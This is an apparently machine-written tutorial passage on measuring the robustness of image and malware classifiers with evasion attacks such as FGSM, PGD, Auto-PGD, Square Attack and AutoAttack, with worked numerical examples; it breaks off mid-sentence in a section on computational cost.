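# Repeated evasion attacks for testing and training robust models

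## Evasion attacks and what repeating them measures

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into ships and deer, or PDF files into harmless and malicious. An evasion attack is a search for a small change to one input that makes an already trained classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the model. Spammers do this when they disguise the words that a mail filter looks for. Researchers do it to their own models, usually once for every example in a test set, because the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly is a measure of how well it withstands small changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the usual name for the changed input that a successful attack returns, "adversarial example".

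### Local robustness at one input

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly. To do this, training uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. An attacker who knows the model can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. Many attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), follow that gradient in small steps.

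The change to the image must be limited, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the ship with a deer, and the model would then be right to change its answer. A norm defines how to measure the size of the change δ, and the perturbation limit ε caps that size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses limits small enough that the true class should stay the same. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, its ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

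Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to input x, and y for the correct class. The model is locally robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which x + δ is a valid input.

Some papers use a slightly different condition, requiring only that the prediction stay the same, f(x + δ) = f(x). Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) do this in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, as does *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). A model that makes the same wrong prediction for x and every allowed x + δ meets this condition, so robust accuracy needs the version that compares the prediction with y. Usage also differs in the attack literature. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers, but not all, speak of an adversarial example only if the original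 input is correctly classified.

Robustness is hard to verify because the definition must hold "for every δ". Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only 784 grey pixels each, can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the limit. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under the usual norms is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case.

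Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while changes about a sixteenth of that size, found by search, reduced it to 0%. Researchers therefore use attacks, which search where errors are likely.

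### The test-set loop

Running the search over a whole test set takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a test example x with correct class y. If the answer is already wrong, mark the example as broken and go on to the next.
2. Otherwise run the evasion attack on x with perturbation limit ε.
3. If the attack returns a valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, mark the example as broken. If it returns nothing of the kind, mark the example as surviving.
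4. After the last example, divide the number of survivors by the number of examples.

The result is the model's robust accuracy under this attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, observes that the attacker can optimise evasion samples one at a time, independently of each other. A computer can therefore search for many samples in parallel, and a failed search on one image does not affect the others.

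With ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, and the loop returns clean accuracy, the ordinary share of correct answers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy as a function of the limit. If d(x) is the size of the smallest error-causing change that the attack found for x, with d(x) = 0 for an example that the model already gets wrong, then

ρ(ε) = (number of test examples with d(x) > ε) / (number of test examples),

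and ρ(0) is clean accuracy. The two figures can lie as far apart as percentages allow. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network of ordinary design with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

Some papers report an attack success rate instead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of successes by the size of the whole test set. This rate equals one minus robust accuracy if examples the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. Dividing by only the examples it originally classified correctly gives a different number from the same run, so the denominator is worth checking before comparing papers.

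### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Local robustness must hold for every permitted change, so one counterexample disproves it. When an attack returns an adversarial example x′, anyone can verify it by measuring the distance from x to x′ and running the model once on x′, without having to trust the attack.

A failed attack leaves the question where it was. The search visited some of the permitted inputs and found no error among them, and an error may sit among the ones it did not visit. Mu and Lim keep the two facts apart in their definitions. Their "adversarial robustness" holds at an input when no adversarial example exists there, and they class it as intractable to compute. Their "adversarial accuracy" holds when the model is right about the input and a particular attack has found no adversarial example yet, which anyone can compute. Every input with the first property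 has the second, but some inputs with the second lack the first. Counting over the test set therefore gives

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured by attack.

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while formal proof methods give a lower bound, called certified accuracy. For text classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) concludes from this asymmetry that a successful attack is unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, while a failed attack should be reported with a description of the search that failed.

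Adding a further attack's successes to those of earlier attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has reached. In the paper's version, the top CIFAR-10 model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, and 66.56% after the model's developers added another attack. These numbers do not determine whether a much better attack would lower the accuracy by another hundredth of a point or by ten points. A result of 0% is exact because robust accuracy cannot be negative, so for the network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, the upper bound equals the true value on those test images.

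The gap also makes comparisons between models risky. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues argue that a fixed set of attacks gives no way to tell which. A model can rank above another just because it is harder to search, without being more robust.

Robustness estimates are also uncertain because a test set is a finite sample. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen caution that local robustness around the inputs in a test set does not guarantee anything about unseen inputs. If the sample is representative, sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Error from weak attacks always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test examples does not reduce it.

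### A worked example

For a linear classifier, the worst possible change to an input has an exact formula, so an attack's result can be checked against the correct answer. For example, a model with three input features and two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, might compute the score w·x + b with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and predict the class from the sign of the score. The signed margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct, and its size is how much an attacker has to reduce it to change the prediction.

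A change δ shifts the signed margin by y(w·δ). Suppose y = +1 and each feature may move by at most ε. The attacker reduces the margin most by lowering the first and third features by ε and raising the second by ε, which reduces it by 2ε + 1ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. For y = −1, all three directions flip and the reduction is the same. The factor 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights, their ℓ1 norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the general identity that the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is ε‖w‖₁. The model is thus locally robust at an input exactly when its signed margin exceeds 3.5ε.

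The table covers five test examples with ε = 0.2, so the largest possible drop is 0.7. It shows the worst case and a weak attack that moves each feature in the right direction but by only 0.1, achieving half the possible drop.

| Example | Signed margin | After the worst change | After the weak attack | Change per feature at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.057 |
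| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.400 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.65 | already wrong |
| Share correct | 80% | 40% | 60% | |

Clean accuracy is 80%, true robust accuracy is 40%, and accuracy under the weak attack is 60%. The last two differ because the attack fails to reach an adversarial example that exists for example 2. An evaluator who sees only the attack's output counts three examples as robust and cannot tell that one of them is not. The gap can grow with the limit. At ε = 0.41, true robust accuracy is 0%, but accuracy under an attack that again achieves half the possible drop is still 40%.

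Example 5 shows how the choice of definition affects measured robustness. At ε = 0.05, no change can shift a margin by more than 0.175, so the model's answer is stable on all five inputs. The model is therefore locally robust at 100% of them under the "same answer as before" condition, but its robust accuracy is 80% because one of the stable answers is wrong.

Random guessing does worse than the weak attack. If the attacker moves each of the three features by the full 0.2 in a direction chosen by coin toss, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Three of them break example 1 and only one breaks example 2. With 784 features and no zero weights, only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations is the worst case.

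An attacker can also shift a linear model's score further when the model has more features, even if the limit on each feature's change stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if each of n features can change by at most ε, the largest shift in the score is εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst-case change at ε = 0.25.

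Neural networks have no such formula, so an evaluator must rely on whatever the search finds. In practice, some attacks fall well short of their potential. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the combined best results of all the attacks in their benchmark. The same variant of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, a gap they attribute to details such as the loss function and the number of restarts.

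### Early history, and the loop as a defence

Work on evasion began with spam. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces it to papers by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Lowd and Meek in 2005. Early studies dealt with linear classifiers and a few related types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended the attack to any classifier with a usable gradient. The search follows the gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score for a sample. If a step takes the sample beyond a maximum distance from the original, the search moves it back to that limit.

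Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that identified malicious PDF files from keyword counts. Since removing content can corrupt a PDF, the attack could only add keywords, up to 50 of them, and they plotted the share of malicious files that evaded detection against the number of additions. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Neural networks looked much more robust, but the researchers traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the networks far more often. This change to the attack exposed a false survivor, of the kind in the table above, in one of the first gradient-based evaluations.

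Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to image recognition in the same year. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, using a general-purpose optimiser that could only approximate the minimum, and found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. They also trained a small digit classifier on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error on unchanged digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with standard regularisation. The searches took a lot of computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues replaced them with a single step that computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

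That meant it took little computation to run the loop on training examples as a defence. In this procedure, called adversarial training, the developer attacks each training example, keeps the correct label, and trains the model on the changed input. The model's weights change during training, unlike in the test-set loop, so the developer has to generate new attacks against the current version. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier's error rate on single-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% when they trained it this way. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, and two such models still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The 17.9% is only a lower bound on the model's worst-case error, because it was measured with the same single-step attack used in training and a stronger search could have found more errors.

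## Choosing the perturbation limit and the attack

Before running the test-set loop, an evaluator has to decide which changes to allow and how much the attacker knows about the model. These decisions define what the loop measures, and the choice of attack determines how close the measurement comes to the true robust accuracy.

### The norm

Each norm describes a different kind of attacker. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value separately. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the change, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels or values changed. For CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues use the usual limits of 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1.

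A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The ℓ∞ limit allows a shift of eight brightness steps in every number. The ℓ2 limit allows a shift of about 2.3 steps in every number, or of half the full range in a single number. The ℓ1 limit allows a shift of about one step in every number, or of the full range, from 0 to 1, in 12 numbers.

Robustness under one norm is a poor predictor of robustness under the others. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models, and the best one under ℓ∞, the norm its developers had trained it for, came in the bottom half under each of the other three. An ℓ∞ score is therefore a poor guide if the likely attacker can alter only a few pixels.

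### The perturbation limit

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a small limit based on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no reason to react to smaller changes. This supports a limit of about 1/255, well below the usual ones. At the other extreme, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than half the range can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

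Between those two extremes, the limit is partly a judgement about when an image stops showing what it showed before, and partly a convention. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and later researchers mostly kept that number, which makes results comparable. Croce and Hein (2020) tested published defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Of the CIFAR-10 models they tested, 25 came with a limit of 8/255 and another three with 0.031, which is almost the same. Croce and colleagues also took the limits for their leaderboard from the existing literature.

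The limit for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, used to be higher. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reported that 16/255 had become the norm. It illustrated the problem with a photograph of a bobsled, where an attack at 16/255 erased the kerb beside the track and added faint images to the white background, slightly changing the picture's content. Croce and Hein tested their ImageNet model at 4/255, and the leaderboard uses the same limit.

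A limit of 4/255 is reasonable for two reasons, although neither determines that exact value. First, an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and in a linear model the largest shift in the score that a given limit allows grows with the number of values. Second, the limit separates models well. The ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested scored between 27.7% and 53.9% under AutoAttack, whereas a limit at which every model scored close to 0% or close to its clean accuracy would give no useful ranking.

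The appropriate limit depends on the data. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had justified a similar value, 0.25, by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits after such a change. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets but 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of small greyscale images, to avoid accidentally changing the true labels.

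Changes of 8/255 are sometimes visible, although papers often describe such changes as invisible. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at that limit changed images by an average of 0.067 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that gives identical images a score of 0. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it scored 0.074. People who looked closely could see the change in a minority of the images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people were poor at spotting attacks with small limits and far better with larger ones, and suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice. For CIFAR-10, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the point at which a change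 becomes visible higher, at 16 brightness steps, and the point at which people can no longer recognise the class at 30.

Measuring robust accuracy requires only that the perturbation not change the correct answer, and by these estimates 8/255 is well below the size that would change it. If a person will look at the inputs and might notice an attack, visibility also matters, and the evaluator has good reason to test smaller limits as well.

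### Small changes as a model of real attackers

A real attacker rarely has to keep every pixel within eight brightness steps (8/255) of its original value. A spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still sells the product. The PDF attacker in the experiment by Biggio and colleagues could only add keywords, a restriction that a norm limit alone would not enforce. Someone who uploads a forbidden image can rotate it, crop it or shift its colours, which can change pixel values by far more than that while leaving the subject obvious.

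Croce and colleagues accept this criticism in part. They call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient, and list alternatives that researchers are developing, such as spatial distortions and changes to an image's colours. They argue for keeping the norms because they are simple and well studied, and because models trained to resist such changes have proved useful for other purposes, such as transfer to new tasks. An attacker with more freedom can also make these small changes, so a low score is still informative, but a high score gives no assurance about rotated or recoloured images.

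### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or build and attack a substitute model, hoping that the adversarial examples also fool the real one.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the source of the gradients affects an attack on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained adversarially. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used gradients from a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when it used gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images.

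An evaluator who wants to know whether adversarial examples exist should therefore use white-box access, which a model's owner always has. Croce and colleagues assume this access in their leaderboard. A score from attacks built on a substitute model measures only how the model would fare against an outsider with that substitute. Black-box attacks still belong in a white-box evaluation because they work even when the model's gradients are useless.

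### From one step to many

The single-step attack from the previous section is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Writing L(x, y) for the loss on input x with correct class y, and ∇L for its gradient with respect to the pixels, the attack computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

It then clips any value outside the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. A model pass is one forward or backward run of the model on one example. Generating the attack takes two passes, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

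The attack uses the sign of the gradient because of the ℓ∞ limit. This limit lets each pixel change by up to ε independently, so the attacker changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, however small the gradient. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attacker does better to change pixels more where the gradient is large. The ℓ2 version, described in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length and moves the input in that direction.

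On a linear model such as the one in the worked example, FGSM finds the worst change exactly. A neural network is only roughly linear near x, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. The 2018 survey cites FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 brightness steps. The true worst-case error can only rise with the limit, so a nearly flat result over a sixteenfold range suggests that a single long step makes poor use of the larger limits.

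PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at x₀, either the original input x or a random point within the limit around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Move each pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back onto the set of permitted inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model errs or the planned number of steps runs out.

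As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

Projection means moving to the nearest permitted input. Under the ℓ∞ norm this is easy, because each pixel can be handled separately: the attack clips pixel i to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Under the ℓ2 norm, if a point z lies further than ε from x, the attack shrinks the change to length ε,

z ← x + ε · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂,

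and then clips to the valid pixel range, which can only bring the point closer to x. The ℓ2 version also steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign.

The strength of the attack depends on its settings. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Seven steps cover at most 14/255, which is enough to reach the limit from the original image but not to cross the full permitted range of 16/255. Their strongest PGD test used 20 steps of the same size. The network described above had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

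Restarting from new random points also helps. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% against an attack that took 40 steps from one starting point, and 90.4% against one that took 40 steps from each of 20 starting points. Cinà and colleagues note that many libraries return the last point the attack reached instead of the best one, so an attack that causes an error at one step but not at the last can be recorded as a failure.

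Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD, though they conceded that isolated better points might exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own public CIFAR-10 model, whose reported robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% when it was later tested with AutoAttack. PGD has done much worse on many other models, and Croce and Hein attribute the failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function.

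### Auto-PGD

With a fixed step size, the evaluator has to guess a good value for each model. Large steps cover the permitted region quickly but jump over the best points, and small steps can get stuck near where they started. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps for most step sizes, so running PGD longer does not necessarily strengthen the attack.

Their Auto-PGD chooses the step size itself and leaves only the number of iterations to the user. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range for a pixel. Each update takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point u and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

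uₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + ηₜ · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ),

where ηₜ is the current step size. The second line gives the search some momentum, which steadies it while the steps are long.

At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step. It does so in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
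- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each interval after that is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely in its early iterations and refines the best point it has found in its later ones, and a longer run gives it more iterations for both.

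Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the others, PGD worked best with the largest step size, 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have misleading gradients, so PGD with such large steps succeeds by behaving more like a random search.

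### The loss that the attack increases

An attack is meant to produce a wrong answer, but the answer changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The attack therefore increases a loss that serves as a proxy for error. In the same 43-model comparison, changing this loss had a larger effect than changing the version of PGD. With cross-entropy as the loss, switching from the best single version of PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average measured robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Keeping Auto-PGD and changing the loss lowered it further, to 48.53%.

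Let s be the model's score for the correct class and r its highest score for any wrong class. The model errs when r exceeds s.

**Cross-entropy** is the loss that most classifiers train on. The model turns its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. One weakness of cross-entropy as an attack objective is that a higher loss doesn't always mean the model is closer to an error. Suppose there are ten classes. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, its answer is correct and the loss is 1.61. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

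The other weakness is that the gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Every term in the gradient is multiplied by either 1 − p or the probability of a wrong class, and these all approach zero as p approaches 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers and makes it no more robust. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while the same attack with a loss unaffected by rescaling reduced it to 41.16%.

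**The margin loss** is r − s. Carlini and Wagner introduced it for attacks, and many papers call it the CW loss. It is positive exactly when the model errs, and it does not flatten out when the model is confident. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical problems too.

**The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss**, which Croce and Hein designed to remove that dependence, divides the margin by another difference between scores ("logits" is another word for scores):

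DLR = (r − s) / (a − c),

where a is the highest of all the scores and c the third highest. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by one, leaves the ratio unchanged. For a correctly classified input it lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when the model errs.

The table shows a model that gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 3, where the first class is correct, and a copy of that model with all its scores multiplied by 100.

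| Loss | Original scores | Scores × 100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.128 | 0 after rounding | Gradient vanishes for very confident models |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | Depends on the scale of the scores |
| DLR | −0.286 | −0.286 | Needs at least three classes and usable gradients |

On individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. Cross-entropy, however, did slightly better than DLR in Croce and Hein's tests on models with a random component, which may answer the same input differently from one run to the next. It keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first wrong answer, which makes the error more likely to recur.

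An attack can also aim at a particular wrong class. The targeted DLR loss replaces r in the numerator with the target's score t and changes the denominator to a − (c + d)/2, where d is the fourth-highest score. Any wrong answer still counts as a success, so the target only steers the search. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs per image with five untargeted runs from random starting points. On datasets other than MNIST, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points.

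### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD need a limit before they can start. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ being a valid input.

For a linear model, a formula gives the answer, and the last column of the table in the worked example shows it for the ℓ∞ norm. For neural networks, the answer has to be found by search, and the main attacks differ in how they balance keeping the change small against causing an error.

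DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, treats the network as linear around the current point. It computes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, takes the step, and repeats until the real network's prediction changes. It is fast, but it stops soon after crossing a boundary and does not search for a closer crossing.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the same period, combines both aims in one quantity. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

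‖δ‖₂² + c · max(s − r, 0),

where s and r are the scores at x + δ and c is a constant, unrelated to the c in the DLR formula. If c is too small, the search keeps the change tiny and never causes an error. If c is too large, it causes an error with a needlessly big change. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c, narrowing in on the smallest one that works, which makes it thorough but slow.

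The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, approximates the class boundary by a flat surface, as DeepFool does, but pulls each step back towards the original input to keep the change small. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's score at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen wrong class. FAB works poorly on models with random components because it returns points very close to a boundary, where a slight variation in the model's output can undo the misclassification.

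The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) works like PGD with a changing perturbation limit. When the current point causes an error, the attack tightens the limit to below the size of the smallest successful change so far. When it doesn't, the attack loosens the limit. The search therefore moves back and forth across the class boundary while the limit settles near the size of the smallest successful change the attack can find. Scionis and colleagues used the same idea to turn Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack.

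Each of these attacks returns a distance d(x) for every test example, from which the evaluator can compute robust accuracy at any limit. In the worked example, the distances were 0.057, 0.171, 0.257 and 0.400, and the model already misclassified the fifth example. Robust accuracy is the share of all five examples with distances above the limit, so a single run gives 80% at ε = 0.05, 60% at 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.3. Running PGD at ε = 0.2 would give only the 40% figure, because an example that survives might still fail at a larger limit, and a successful attack may use a change too large for a smaller limit. AutoAttack also works at one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten limits for each model to draw a curve.

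The smallest adversarial perturbation found by a search may be larger than the true minimum, so every point on the resulting accuracy curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as with PGD.

### Square Attack

All the attacks so far follow gradients. Square Attack, published by Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, instead searches at random, using only the model's output scores. At each step it picks a randomly placed square of the image and shifts each colour within it up or down to the edge of its permitted range. It runs the model once on the result, keeps the change if it improves the loss, and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search goes on, so later steps make finer changes.

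A search without gradients needs many more steps and finds fewer errors on ordinary models. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the tests by Croce and Hein, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left a robust accuracy of 66.63%, while Auto-PGD with targeted DLR left 59.54%. But Square Attack does better on some models. One model in the same tests had a discontinuous output, which makes gradients unreliable. Square Attack left it with a robust accuracy of 20.44% and Auto-PGD with targeted DLR left 32.34%, while targeted FAB did not break a single image. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on most of the MNIST models, where gradients had no such obvious problem.

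### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack runs four of these methods in a fixed order, with settings that stay the same for every model:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in one run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB, also in nine runs of 100 iterations.
4. Square Attack, in one run of up to 5,000 steps.

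The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are only nine of the 999.

An example counts as broken once any of the four attacks succeeds, and each attack runs only on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break. This gives the same result as running all four on every example, with less computation. The first attack breaks almost every example on a weak model, but most examples on a robust model go through all four, including the 5,000 steps of Square Attack.

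The benefit of combining attacks depends on the model. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model just mentioned, all four attacks together left 59.53% of images correctly classified, one image in 10,000 fewer than targeted Auto-PGD alone. On another CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack, targeted FAB, left 31.19%, and all four together left 29.35%. The other three attacks succeeded on some images where targeted FAB had failed.

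### Which attack to run

A single PGD run is suitable for checking a model every few rounds during training, when the developer needs a quick result. A run of 20 steps takes about 40 model passes per image. If accuracy under attack is near 0%, no stronger attack is necessary. If it is high, the developer has learned little until a stronger attack confirms it. A second run with the margin or DLR loss is a better use of time than more steps with cross-entropy, because it guards against vanishing gradients.

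AutoAttack is the usual choice for results that will be compared with published ones. It has no settings to tune, so developers can't make their own models look good by accidentally choosing weak settings, and the main leaderboard uses it at the standard perturbation limits. Croce and Hein describe it as the minimum test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These models need attacks designed specifically for them.

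A set of minimum-norm attacks makes more sense when no single limit is obviously right, or when the evaluator cares about the ℓ0 norm, which AutoAttack does not cover. Scionis and colleagues built such sets by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving extra model passes to whichever attack improved the results most per pass. With 12,000 passes per image, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack at its own standard limit on 29 of 30 models under ℓ2 and on 20 under ℓ1. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2, they reduced measured robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack remains slightly stronger for producing one number at the standard ℓ∞ limit, where the sets matched or beat it on only 13 of the 30 models, though the differences were mostly a few tenths of a point.

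All the attacks in these sets rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks give unreliable results for defences that disrupt gradients. An evaluator who uses one of these sets on a model with unusual components should also run Square Attack on the images for which every attack in the set failed.

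## Sample size, attack budget and cost of a test-set run

Measuring clean accuracy takes one forward pass per test example, while measuring robust accuracy takes from about two hundred to nearly ten thousand passes per example, depending on the attack and whether it succeeds on that example. An evaluator with limited computing time therefore has to balance the number of examples against the computation spent on each.

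### The cost of one example

Scionis and colleagues recorded how many passes AutoAttack used on each of their 30 models, with 1,000 test images per model. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack averaged 192 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

The averages differ so much because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. Suppose a broken image costs B passes, a surviving image costs S, and a share r of the images survives. Then

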